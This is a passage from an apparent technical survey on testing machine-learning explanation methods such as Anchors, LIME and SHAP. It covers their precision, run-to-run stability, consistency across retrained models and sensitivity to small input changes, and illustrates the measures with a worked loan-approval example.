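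A rule fails this check if it has a single exception among millions of inputs, whereas Anchors allows exceptions, so the 80.5% failure rate on the income data does not show how many rules missed the 95% target. The exception may also describe a person who could not exist. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, repeats these figures as evidence against Anchors but acknowledges that they treat all inputs as possible. He adds that later work, which took account of background knowledge inferred about the features, found less negative results on average.

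Some exceptions are real, however. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, Anchors explained that a model classified a pit viper as a reptile because the snake has no hair, milk, teeth or fins. The animal dataset also includes a toad that meets all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The repaired rule has six conditions, including a tail and no legs, which exclude the toad.

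### Counting the exceptions

To find out how far precision falls short, one has to count the exceptions. In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, did this for binarized neural networks, whose weights and internal signals take only the values −1 and 1. Such a network can be written as a logical formula. They combined it with the rule and a description of the valid inputs, and calculated

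precision = (inputs that satisfy the rule and get the stated output) / (inputs that satisfy the rule).

The researchers could not compute exact counts even for these small networks, so they used a program that approximates the counts with a known margin of error. They compared the result with the precision that Anchors had reported for 300 random inputs from each of three datasets, which averaged over 99%.

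| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 13 points | 8 points |
| Recidivism | 25 points | 21 points |
| Income | 34 points | 20 points |

On the income data, rules with a reported precision of about 99% held for only about 65% of the inputs they applied to. The last column covers only inputs that differ from the original in at most half of the features not named in the rule. This comparison is fairer because Anchors is meant to explain the model's behaviour around one input, but the gaps are still large on two of the three datasets.

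### Which inputs should count

These gaps are hard to reconcile with the precision of 93% or more that Ribeiro and colleagues measured on the same three datasets. Both the models and the inputs differed. The counting audit gives every valid combination of feature values equal weight, while a test set contains combinations in the proportions in which they occur.

The loan model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the bank has 200 customers. Of the 100 with a long account history, 98 have a steady income or savings, but only 50 of the other 100 do. Among real customers, "if C, approve" has a precision of 98%. If we hold C fixed and take income and savings from a random customer, as Anchors would, the precision is 148/200, or 74%. If all combinations are equally likely, it is 75%. A logical search would reject the rule.

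All of these figures are accurate, and the 98% is the right one for predicting the bank's decisions about its present customers. But the rule is a poor explanation, because C has no effect on any decision. The lower figures show this because they break the link between account history and the features that matter. Equal weighting can also lower the score of a good rule for failing on combinations that never occur. One remedy is to take account of constraints between features. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring these constraints can also produce a very large number of redundant sufficient reasons.

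The choice of inputs does not explain every failure. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) also ran Anchors with uniformly sampled data, to match the inputs used in the audit. Anchors' rules still were not both precise and short, and they often included features that the decision tree had not tested on the way to its output. The tree shows exactly which features it tested, so the fault is in Anchors' search or estimates.

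Other audits are more favourable. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), all of Anchors' rules had a measured local precision above the 95% target. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) compared the features in Anchors' rules with those that appear most often in minimal sufficient reasons. The two mostly agreed, but in more than 2,000 cases they had no feature in common. Some disagreement is expected, because a rule can be a sufficient reason even if its features rarely appear in other sufficient reasons.

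Conflicts between rules can be found without choosing a distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that two rules with opposite outputs might apply to the same input, but considered this unlikely. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) found in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that Anchors does not prevent such conflicts. They combine the conditions of both rules with known constraints, for example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000, and use a solver to check whether any input satisfies them all. In the loan example, "if C, approve" and "if neither A nor B, refuse" both apply to the applicant with only a long account history. At least one of these rules must be wrong about that applicant, whatever the model's output.

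### Explanations that share an output

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, extend the idea of precision to other kinds of explanation. For an input x, they define

sufficiency(x) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that the explanation of x also applies to z ]

consistency(x) = P[ f(z) = f(x), given that z receives the same explanation as x ].

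They then average each over all inputs. For an Anchors rule, sufficiency is exactly the precision. (It is unrelated to the sufficiency loss of DeYoung and colleagues.)

Dasgupta and colleagues use "consistency" differently from Nauta and colleagues, to mean that inputs with identical explanations get identical outputs. A method that attributes an approval to income on one run and to savings on the next could still be perfectly consistent in this sense, as long as everyone who receives either explanation is approved.

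Consistency and sufficiency can also give different scores. Suppose a method explains approvals with "long account history" whenever the applicant has one, explains the other approvals with "income or savings", and explains refusals with "neither income nor savings". All three applicants who receive "long account history" are approved, so consistency is 100%. But one refused applicant also has a long account history, so the explanation's sufficiency is 75%. Sufficiency is the better evidence of correctness because a method can achieve perfect consistency by citing an irrelevant feature only for approved applicants.

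Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP has perfect consistency, which follows from the completeness axiom. If two inputs have the same attributions, they have the same sum of attributions, so their scores must be equal. As the loan example showed, attributions can have the right sum and still credit the wrong features.

Both measures need explanations that recur. In an experiment on film reviews, highlighting the word with the largest weight in a linear model had an estimated sufficiency of 0.71, compared with 0.61 for anchors and 0.48 for always highlighting the first word. Highlighting every word scored 0, although its true sufficiency is 1, because no explanation applied to a second review. A low estimate may therefore reflect a lack of data rather than a bad explanation. In another test, a decision tree with 2,048 leaves served as its own explanation, so the true value was again 1, but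 the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9.

The scores also depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group, at 0.934, and SHAP had the highest in the other, at 0.885. A bank that chose its explanation method using last year's applicants would have to recheck that choice if the mix of applicants changed.

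### Precision, coverage and length

Adding a condition to a rule usually makes it more precise, but it also makes the rule longer and can only reduce its coverage. The method in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, searches for the shortest rule that meets the precision target, using length as a proxy for the reader's effort. Anchors (2018) compares coverage directly, because two rules of equal length can apply to very different numbers of cases.

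Raising the precision target can reduce a rule's coverage. For one person in the income data, Dasgupta and colleagues ran Anchors with a target of 50% and then 95%. The first rule applied to 7,438 test records and was right for 95% of them. The second, with extra conditions, was right for 98% but applied to only 1,690, so precision rose by three percentage points while coverage fell by more than three-quarters. The loss is even greater near a decision threshold, and Ribeiro and colleagues show a borderline case where the rule needed nine of the person's twelve features.

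*ReasonX* (2026) found the same pattern for Anchors over 100 test cases, with longer rules and lower coverage as the required confidence rose. For its own method, which takes rules from a surrogate decision tree, coverage rose instead. This was because the method returned no rule when the tree was not confident enough, so the average left out more of the difficult cases as the requirement rose. Coverage should therefore be reported with the share of cases that received a rule.

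Another approach fixes the explanation's length and accepts whatever precision results. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) notes that fully guaranteed reasons are often too large to be practical, and looks for the best set of at most k features, either for one input or for the whole model. The best set for one input can differ from the best set for the whole model. With k = 1, income is a perfect explanation for the loan applicant, but across all eight applicants it determines the decision for only the four who have it. With k = 2, income and savings together determine the decision for all eight. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) seeks guarantees on precision and size, using only queries to the model.

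Since single precise rules tend to be narrow, describing more of a model's behaviour takes several. Ribeiro and colleagues pick rules from a large pool so that each new one covers as many remaining cases as possible. Ten rules chosen this way covered about half of the test cases, whereas single rules for one of the models covered 4.8% on average. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, optimise the whole set at once, balancing accuracy and coverage against the number, length and overlap of the rules. Their method learns a classifier from labelled data, but if the labels are another model's outputs, the result is a surrogate for that model. For the loan, this objective would favour "if A, approve; if B, approve; otherwise refuse". Adding "if A and C, approve" would make the set longer without changing any outputs.

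The best rule set depends on how heavily one penalises length relative to accuracy. *CFIRE* (2025) compares its method, which combines local explanations into a global rule set, with an idealised version of Anchors. The idealised Anchors did better on precision and on the F1 score, which balances precision with the share of relevant cases found, in 8 of 14 comparisons, but it used up to three times as many terms.

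### Why high fidelity does not establish correctness

A surrogate can have high fidelity because it relies on a feature correlated with those the model uses, like the postcode that stood in for income in an earlier example. Suppose everyone in the bank's test set with income or savings also has a long account history, and nobody else does. The surrogate "approve if C, otherwise refuse" then has a fidelity of 100% on the test set, although the model does not use C. Over all eight possible applicants, its fidelity is only 50%. The correct surrogate, "approve if A or B, otherwise refuse", also scores 100% on the test set, so the bank cannot use fidelity on that set to tell which explanation is correct.

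The bank could tell them apart by querying the model on applicants who have savings but a short account history. This works for three features, but a model with hundreds has too many combinations to query, so an experimenter has to guess which ones would expose a false explanation. A larger test set drawn from the same customers would not help, because it would contain the same coincidence.

Even a perfect match on every possible input doesn't show how the model reaches its outputs. The loan formula, a lookup table of its results and a tree that checks savings before income all make the same eight decisions. The difference may not matter to an applicant, but it matters to an engineer who wants to change how the model treats savings, because the change would be made in a different place in each. A related problem affects attributions when models match only on the data. Anders and colleagues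 proved in 2020 that such models can have very different explanation maps.

Low fidelity is much more informative than high fidelity. If a surrogate rejects an applicant whom the model approves, the surrogate is wrong about that applicant, whatever the model's internal reasoning.

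## Repeated runs and retrained models: testing consistency

An explanation can pass every test of correctness even if the method that produced it may give a different one on the next run. Suppose a method explains approvals in the loan example by picking at random between "if A, approve" and "if B, approve". Both rules have 100% precision, so the method is never wrong, but two runs on the same applicant give the same rule only half the time.

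Researchers use the word "consistency" for three different comparisons. Repeating a method on the same model and input tests the method alone, because nothing else changes. Comparing two models that compute the same function tests implementation invariance, which is established by proof. Comparing models retrained with another random seed or another sample of the data is harder to interpret, because these models usually compute different functions, so their correct explanations may differ. Nauta and colleagues cite a careful requirement from Atanasova and colleagues that retrained models should get the same explanations when they follow the same reasoning path.

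### Why repeated runs differ

LIME generates its altered inputs by drawing each feature independently at random from a bell curve fitted to the data. It gives more weight to the inputs closest to the one being explained, and keeps only a few features in its weighted sum. Every run generates new inputs, so the feature weights change, and sometimes the selected features change too.

SHAP varies for a similar reason. For most models, the software uses only a sample of the feature sets. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, point out that it usually also uses a small subset of the reference inputs instead of the whole population. Redrawing either sample changes the attributions.

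Suppose that, in the loan example, the software draws m random orders of the three features and averages the jumps in score. C gets 0.2 every time. A gets 0.6 multiplied by the share of orders in which it comes before B, and B gets the rest of the 0.6. The estimate for A varies between runs around the exact value of 0.3, with a standard error of 0.3/√m.

| Orders drawn | Standard error for A | Chance that two runs rank A and B in opposite ways |
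|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 49% |

Using a hundred times as many orders reduces the error to a tenth, but the ranking of A and B still changes from run to run because their exact values are equal. (The 42% is a little lower only because 100 orders sometimes produce an exact tie.) This may mislead someone who sees only "main reason: steady income", but it will not mislead someone who sees the values 0.301 and 0.299.

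### Two indices for LIME

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, measure repeatability by running LIME several times on the same case. Their Variables Stability Index (VSI) compares the selected features:

VSI = 100 × average of |F₁ ∩ F₂| / p,

where F₁ and F₂ are the sets of features selected in two runs, p is the number of features each run keeps, and the average is over all pairs of runs. If three runs on the loan applicant select {A, C}, {B, C} and {A, C}, the pairs share one, two and one of their two features, and the VSI is 67.

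The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the weights. For each feature, Visani and colleagues take the runs that selected it and calculate a 95% confidence interval around its weight in each one:

weight ± 1.96 × √(variance of the weight).

The CSI is the share of each feature's pairs of intervals that overlap, averaged over the features and multiplied by 100. In the three runs above, suppose the two intervals for A overlap, as do two of the three pairs for C. B was selected only once, so it has no pair to compare. The CSI is then 83, the average of 100 and 67.

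Overlap is a lenient standard. Weights of 0.2 and 0.6 count as equal if each has a margin of 0.25, and LIME produces wide margins when it uses few inputs. A high CSI can therefore come from imprecise estimates, so the interval widths are worth reporting too.

Visani and colleagues tried both indices on a credit model with 20 features, trained on 56,311 loan records from several Italian financial institutions. About 3% of the records came from bad payers. They ran LIME ten times on a good payer, keeping seven features per run. With suitable settings the explanations were stable, and the main reasons were the applicant's credit bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year. With poor settings, LIME gave a different explanation on each run. Calculating the indices took under 12 seconds on a laptop, so there is little excuse for relying on a single run. But they warn that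 LIME's explanations can be consistent across runs and still be far from the model's actual behaviour.

### More samples, wider neighbourhoods and fixed seeds

Drawing more samples is the most direct remedy because it reduces the error itself, but it requires running the model many times.

Another remedy is to change LIME's kernel width, the setting that determines how quickly an input's weight falls with distance. If the kernel is narrow, only a few nearby inputs count and the fit changes from run to run. A wide kernel steadies the fit, but the weighted sum then has to describe a larger and usually more curved part of the model. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) demonstrates this with a one-feature example in which widening the kernel raised the CSI and lowered R², a measure of how closely the weighted sum fits the model. The paper's program lets the user choose the R², such as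 0.9, and searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. In a model of mortality risk, two people needed different widths, so no single setting would have suited both.

The same paper criticises LIME's default penalty on large weights. The penalty helps when data are noisy, but LIME fits its explanation to the model's own outputs, which contain no noise. With a narrow kernel, the penalty pulls the weights towards zero and distorts the explanation.

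Deterministic variants avoid random sampling. One, by Zafar and Khan, uses only the training records, which it groups by similarity. It gives the same explanation every time, but *OptiLIME* notes that the explanation may be poor where there are few training records. An unusual applicant could therefore get the same wrong explanation on every run.

The easiest way to make runs agree is to fix the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that every run draws the same sample. This removes the variation between runs, which was the only visible sign of the estimation error, but it doesn't remove the error. Suppose the bank draws one order for the loan applicant and the fixed seed happens to put A before B. Every run then gives 0.6 for income and 0 for savings, and both values are wrong by 0.3. Anyone who reruns the bank's software will get the same numbers and may take this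 as confirmation that they are correct.

Fixed seeds let an auditor reproduce an explanation that a customer received. They also help in comparing models. Brunet and colleagues used the same samples for every model, so any difference between explanations had to come from the models. To measure sampling error, though, the experimenter has to vary the seed and report the spread. With 100 orders, income's value would be about 0.30 ± 0.06, which is enough to show that its lead over savings in any one run isn't meaningful.

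Drawing more samples or fixing the seed does little to help the method that picks between two rules, because both rules are already exact. A fixed tie-break, such as alphabetical order, would make the method consistent, but this applicant would never see the rule about savings. Giving both rules makes the explanation consistent and more complete.

### Retraining the same network

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained the same types of model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of neurons switched off at random during training). For each pair of trained models, they then trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of the two it described. If that classifier is right with frequency M, the pair's consistency is

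1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|.

It is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. These are the averages for SHAP explanations:

| Model | Task | Model's accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | handwritten digits | 94% | 0.94 |
| Convolutional network | handwritten digits | 99% | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | handwritten digits | 99% | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | handwritten digits | 99% | 0.22 |
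| DenseNet-121 | oedema in chest X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | oedema in chest X-rays | 81% | 0.34 |

The measure is extremely strict. If one model's explanations gave income 0.30 for every applicant and another's gave it 0.31, the classifier could separate them perfectly and the consistency would be 0. The zeros in the table therefore show that the explanations differ systematically, but not by how much. Watson and colleagues chose a sensitive measure to catch small changes.

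Watson and colleagues blame the networks, rather than the explanation methods, for inconsistent explanations across retrained models. Their best evidence is that retrained copies of one network had similar final layers but very different middle layers. The result for the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, fits this view. Its training problem has a single best solution, so retraining produces nearly the same model and the explanations barely change. Watson and colleagues also checked the explanations with infidelity and a measure of sensitivity to small input changes, and found that both correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). The weak correlations are a reason not to use either measure as a substitute for retraining, but they do not prove that the explanations were correct.

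### MeGe and ReCo

In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) also take the models' predictions into account. They divide the data into five parts and train five networks, leaving a different part out of each network's training data. For every image, they compare the explanation from the network that did not train on it with the explanations from the networks that did. The distance between two explanations is 1 minus the absolute value of their rank correlation.

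They sort the distances into two groups. One contains the cases where both networks classify the image correctly, and the other contains those where exactly one does. They ignore cases where both are wrong. Mean generalisability, or MeGe, uses only the first group:

MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance when both are correct).

It is close to 1 if an explanation hardly changes when the image is left out of training. Relative consistency, or ReCo, is based on the idea that networks with contradictory predictions should have different explanations. It looks for a threshold that separates the two groups:

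ReCo is calculated from two shares at each distance threshold. The first is the share of distances up to the threshold where both models are correct, out of all distances up to the threshold. The second is the share of distances above the threshold where only one model is correct, out of all distances above it. The ReCo score is the highest value, across thresholds, of the sum of these shares minus 1.

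Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 when both networks are correct, and 0.3 and 0.6 when only one is. The mean of the first group is 0.233, so MeGe is 1/(1 + 0.233), or 0.81. The best threshold for ReCo is 0.4. Three of the four distances at or below 0.4 come from the first group, and the only distance above it comes from the second, so ReCo is 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75.

On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, RISE had a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59, compared with 0.36 and 0.02 for SmoothGrad. ReCo also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos, the ReCo of raw gradients rose from 0.15 for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.81 for a 1-Lipschitz network, whose output can never change by more than its input does. SmoothGrad's rose from 0.15 to 0.90. GradCAM's hardly changed, and its variant GradCAM++'s fell from 0.49 to 0.24. The two types of network had similar accuracy, so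 Fel and colleagues suggest looking for models that are easier to explain as well as better explanation methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) recommends MeGe and ReCo for both purposes.

MeGe and ReCo scores both fell when the researchers added noise to the networks' weights or trained the networks on wrong labels, while a deletion-based measure of correctness did not. This is the right result for a correctness measure, since an explanation can describe a bad model accurately. But MeGe and ReCo scores depend on both the model and the explanation method, so a low score does not show which one caused it.

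A bad method can also easily score well on MeGe. An edge detector ignores the network, so its output never changes and its MeGe is a perfect 1. Fel and colleagues suspect that methods that multiply by the pixel values have a milder form of this problem, because the image itself makes their maps alike. ReCo gives some protection, since an edge detector produces the same map whether or not the networks agree. But the distance it uses ignores the sign of the correlation, so two maps that rank the pixels in exactly opposite orders count as identical.

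### Equally good models, different reasons

Brunet and colleagues studied the problem where it affects people directly, using two credit datasets and one on car insurance claims. They formed two sets of models for each. One contained 100 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The other contained the best 3% of 1,224 models of several types. They then compared the Shapley values for 1,000 people across every pair of models in a set. The table gives the probability that the five largest attributions differ in their features or signs, and the probability that at least one of them reverses its sign:

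| Dataset | Top five differ, new seed | Top five differ, best 3% | Sign reversal, new seed | Sign reversal, best 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 67% | 90% | 9% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 47% | 70% | 10% | 29% |
| Safe Driver | 61% | 89% | 1% | 24% |

The first two columns overstate the problem, because two models count as different even if only their fifth and sixth features swap places. The reversals are more serious, because an applicant might learn that existing credit lines counted against the application when an equally good model would have counted them in its favour.

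The models' decisions matched far more often than their explanations did. With the threshold set to accept half of the applicants, two models gave a person different decisions in 4% to 13% of cases. The bank also could not find the people with unstable explanations by looking for uncertain predictions. Unstable explanations and uncertain predictions were practically unrelated on two of the datasets, and the link was weak to moderate on the third. Models can give an applicant the same score but different attributions, because an attribution depends on how the score changes around that applicant. For a simple class of linear models, Brunet and colleagues show that the risk of a reversal grows when features are strongly correlated.

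Such differences can be correct. Suppose nearly all of a bank's past customers with a steady income also had savings. One training run might produce the familiar loan formula, and another might produce 0.1 + 0.6 × [A] + 0.2 × [C]. Both give the applicant with all three features a score of 0.9, and they agree on nearly every past customer. The exact Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the first model, but 0.6, 0 and 0.2 for the second. These values reflect a real difference between the models, because if this applicant lost the steady income, the first model would still approve the loan but the second would not.

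In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) investigated whether such differences are usually real. Metamorphic testing is a way to test software without knowing the right output, by checking relations that should hold between outputs. They trained 85 models on each of two datasets, house prices and wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the best. For each pair of models with different top features, they checked whether each model was more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was.

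Under SHAP, the top features differed in 10% to 12% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the check failed 76% of the time for houses and 66% for wine. If sensitivity were unrelated to the explanations, each half of the check would hold about half the time, so the whole check would fail about 75% of the time. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between explanations often come from the explanation method rather than the models.

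This goes further than the test allows, because the test changes one feature at a time and so has the same weakness as single deletion. Suppose a second model adds 0.4 for income or savings, or both, and another 0.4 for account history. For an applicant with all three features, exact Shapley values rank income and savings first in the loan model and account history first in the second model. These attributions are right, but they fail the check because removing income alone changes neither model's score.

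Under LIME, the models had different top features in at most 3% of comparisons. For wine, practically all 27 models had the same top feature on every test input. Either that feature dominates in all of them, or LIME's simple fit smooths away the differences between them. Spieker and colleagues do not determine which. High agreement across retrained models is not by itself evidence of correctness.

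A bank can investigate a particular case by running both models on altered versions of the application. If removing income gives 0.9 in one model and 0.3 in the other, the models treat income differently. If the models' outputs match on every version tested, the explanation method is more likely to be why the explanations differ, although nobody can try every alteration on a large model.

Another response is to combine models, which *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes as a way to make explanations more consistent. In experiments by Watson and colleagues, this helped only a little on digits and hardly at all on X-rays. The ensemble must also make the decisions, since otherwise the bank would be explaining a model it does not use. Marx et al. (2022), in *But Are You Sure?*, instead calculate a set of explanations that very probably includes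 the one for the true process behind the data. This is useful to a scientist studying why people default, but a refused applicant needs to know about the model the bank used to refuse them and, as Brunet and colleagues point out, how long the bank will keep using it.

### Rules learned from resampled data

Retraining can also change a rule set. The usual comparison is to learn rules from several random samples of the same data and measure how many rules each pair of sets has in common. Two standard indices for sets R₁ and R₂ are

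Jaccard index = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|

Dice index = 2 |R₁ ∩ R₂| / (|R₁| + |R₂|).

Suppose one sample of the bank's data yields the rules "if A, approve" and "if B, approve", while another yields "if A, approve" and "if B and C, approve". Both rule sets reject all other applicants. They share one of three distinct rules, so their Jaccard index is 0.33 and their Dice index is 0.5. Yet they give the same decision for seven of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C, differing only for applicants who have savings (B) but neither A nor C.

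The gap is wider for "If neither A nor B, refuse; otherwise approve", which has no rule in common with the first set. Both indices are 0, although the two sets make identical decisions and would be perfectly consistent under the criterion from the 1990s, which compares classifications. Someone who will use the rules to predict decisions needs matching outputs, while someone who has to publish or defend the wording needs matching rules.

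Rules with numerical conditions are harder to compare, because "income above 30,000" and "income above 30,100" count as different rules. The experimenter can first round the thresholds to a common list of cut-off points, but coarse rounding raises the overlap without making the learning more stable. Relatively little work exists on such measures. Dembinsky and colleagues list only one review devoted to rule explanations, Awal and Roy (2024), which covers six metrics.

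### When different methods disagree

Running LIME and SHAP on the same case is a different comparison, because the methods calculate different things. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used such tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees defined disagreement as different top features, a different feature order or opposite signs. All but one thought the numerical values could not be compared across methods.

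The researchers turned these descriptions into six metrics. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Others also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both, and two compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. In the loan example, the exact Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the raw gradients are 0, 0 and 0.2 on the smooth version of the formula. Feature agreement is 0 with k = 1, 0.5 with k = 2, and 1 with k = 3, because there are only three features. Both explanations are correct. They differ because Shapley values divide up the difference from the baseline, while gradients measure the effect of a tiny change.

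Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, for every kind of model and data. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

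Nauta and colleagues classify agreement between methods under coherence, their term for plausibility, rather than consistency or correctness. Researchers usually treat an established method as the expected answer, so a high score shows that a new method matches expectations. But the established method may be wrong, and several methods can share an error. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input × gradient were all wrong on Lee and colleagues' cancellation network, even though they agreed perfectly.

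*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models with agreement between explanation methods as one of the goals. This could be worthwhile if it leads to simpler models, since the common methods give nearly the same explanation when a model is just a weighted sum of its inputs. But this training changes the model to suit the methods, so their agreement is not evidence that they would explain the original model correctly.

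## Small changes of the input: testing continuity

A method that gives the same explanation on every run may still give very different explanations to two nearly identical applicants. To test for this, an experimenter changes an input slightly, runs the method on both versions and measures how much the explanations differ.

Suppose the loan applicant spends the savings. The score stays at 0.9 because the income is enough, but the Shapley values change from (0.3, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0, 0.2), since the 0.6 that was split between income and savings now all goes to income. The straight-line distance between the two explanations is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The main continuity metrics differ in what, if anything, they divide this distance by.

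### What each metric divides by what

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate. Let e(x) be the explanation of the input x, and let x′ be any input within a chosen radius of x. The estimate is

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖,

where the bars denote distance and the maximum runs over all such x′. (A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.) Losing the savings changes one yes/no answer, which is a distance of 1, so the ratio is 0.42.

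Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is

max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖.

The Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit in common neural networks. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the explanation is the raw gradient. At (1, 0.99) the explanation is (1, 0), because only x₁ affects the score. At (1, 1.01) it is (0, 1). The explanation changes by 1.41 and the input by 0.02, so the ratio is 71. If x₂ goes from 0.999 to 1.001, the ratio is 707, while the max-sensitivity is still 1.41.

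Bhatt and colleagues also define average sensitivity, which uses the mean distance instead of the largest, and they count only neighbours for which the model gives the same output. In the loan example, losing either income or savings moves the explanation by 0.42, and losing the account history moves it by 0.2. The average is 0.42 if "same output" means the same score, because only the first two neighbours count, and 0.35 if it means the same decision, because all three do.

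Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use relative changes, so that methods with large and small attributions can be compared. Their relative input stability is

max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖,

with the inner divisions done feature by feature. Relative representation stability replaces the denominator with the relative change in the network's internal signals, and relative output stability replaces it with the change in the raw class scores. Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. A small minimum value for the denominator prevents division by zero.

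| Metric | Change in the explanation | Divided by | When the applicant loses savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | largest distance, relative to the step | distance between the inputs | 0.42 / 1 = 0.42 |
| Max-sensitivity | largest distance | nothing | 0.42 |
| Average sensitivity | mean distance | nothing | 0.42 |
| Relative input stability | relative change | relative change in the input | 1.41 / 1 = 1.41 |
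| Relative representation stability | relative change | relative change in internal signals | the loan formula has none |
| Relative output stability | relative change | change in the class scores | 1.41 / minimum value |

The last row shows a weakness of relative output stability. The score did not change, so the result depends entirely on the minimum value, with 0.001 giving about 1,400 and 0.01 giving about 140. The relative metrics also fail when the starting attribution is zero. If we reverse the comparison and start with the applicant without savings, the formula divides by the attribution of savings, which is 0.

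### Settings that move the score

None of these metrics has a fixed passing score. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare methods with each other because no value of their ratio is right for every purpose. Even these comparisons depend on several settings.

With yes/no features, a radius below 1 leaves the loan applicant with no neighbours. If one answer may change, the max-sensitivity is 0.42. If two may change, it rises to 0.47, because losing both income and account history gives the explanation (0, 0.6, 0). A larger radius can never lower the maximum. For categorical data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each case only with real cases from the test set, which avoids inventing people but may leave few neighbours. Numerical features need a common scale first, because otherwise the same radius could be a trivial change in annual income and a large one in years of employment.

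The method of finding neighbours matters as much. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for the worst neighbour with an optimiser, using 200 trial explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because they are slow. Agarwal and colleagues draw 50 neighbours at random. A random draw hits the worst case only by luck, so the maxima from the two methods are not comparable. The type of noise also matters. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) cites an earlier study by Pawlicki, which found that shuffling feature values disturbed SHAP more than the other kinds of noise tested.

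The result also depends on how the distance between explanations is measured. Straight-line distance depends on the size of the attributions, while a rank correlation or a count of shared top features depends only on their order. If the attributions for income and savings go from 0.301 and 0.299 to 0.299 and 0.301, the straight-line distance is tiny but the top feature has changed. Multiplying every attribution by ten also multiplies max-sensitivity by ten, so a method can seem stable just because its attributions are small. Measuring relative changes fixes this but gives weight to trivial features, such as one whose attribution triples from 0.001 to 0.003.

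### Same prediction, different explanation

For *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 ImageNet photos that a network classified correctly. They explained each classification with raw gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. In the mildest test, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 brightness levels, which is barely visible. For all three methods, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average.

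That figure makes the change look larger than it is, because the top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of a 224 × 224 photo, and a highlight that shifts to neighbouring pixels counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

Deliberate changes to the image did alter the map. The researchers used up to 300 small steps to find the change that moved the map most without changing the predicted class or having much effect on the network's confidence. In one photo of a trailer truck, the highlighted region moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disturb, but its maps could still be changed.

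Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similar case with a photo of a bull mastiff. The network's probability for the breed was 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, yet the two gradient maps were very different. On handwritten digits, the worst-case changes affected every method they tried, LIME the most.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. They took a photo x and a target map t, which was usually the explanation of some other photo, and searched for an altered photo x′ that made the following sum small:

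‖e(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖².

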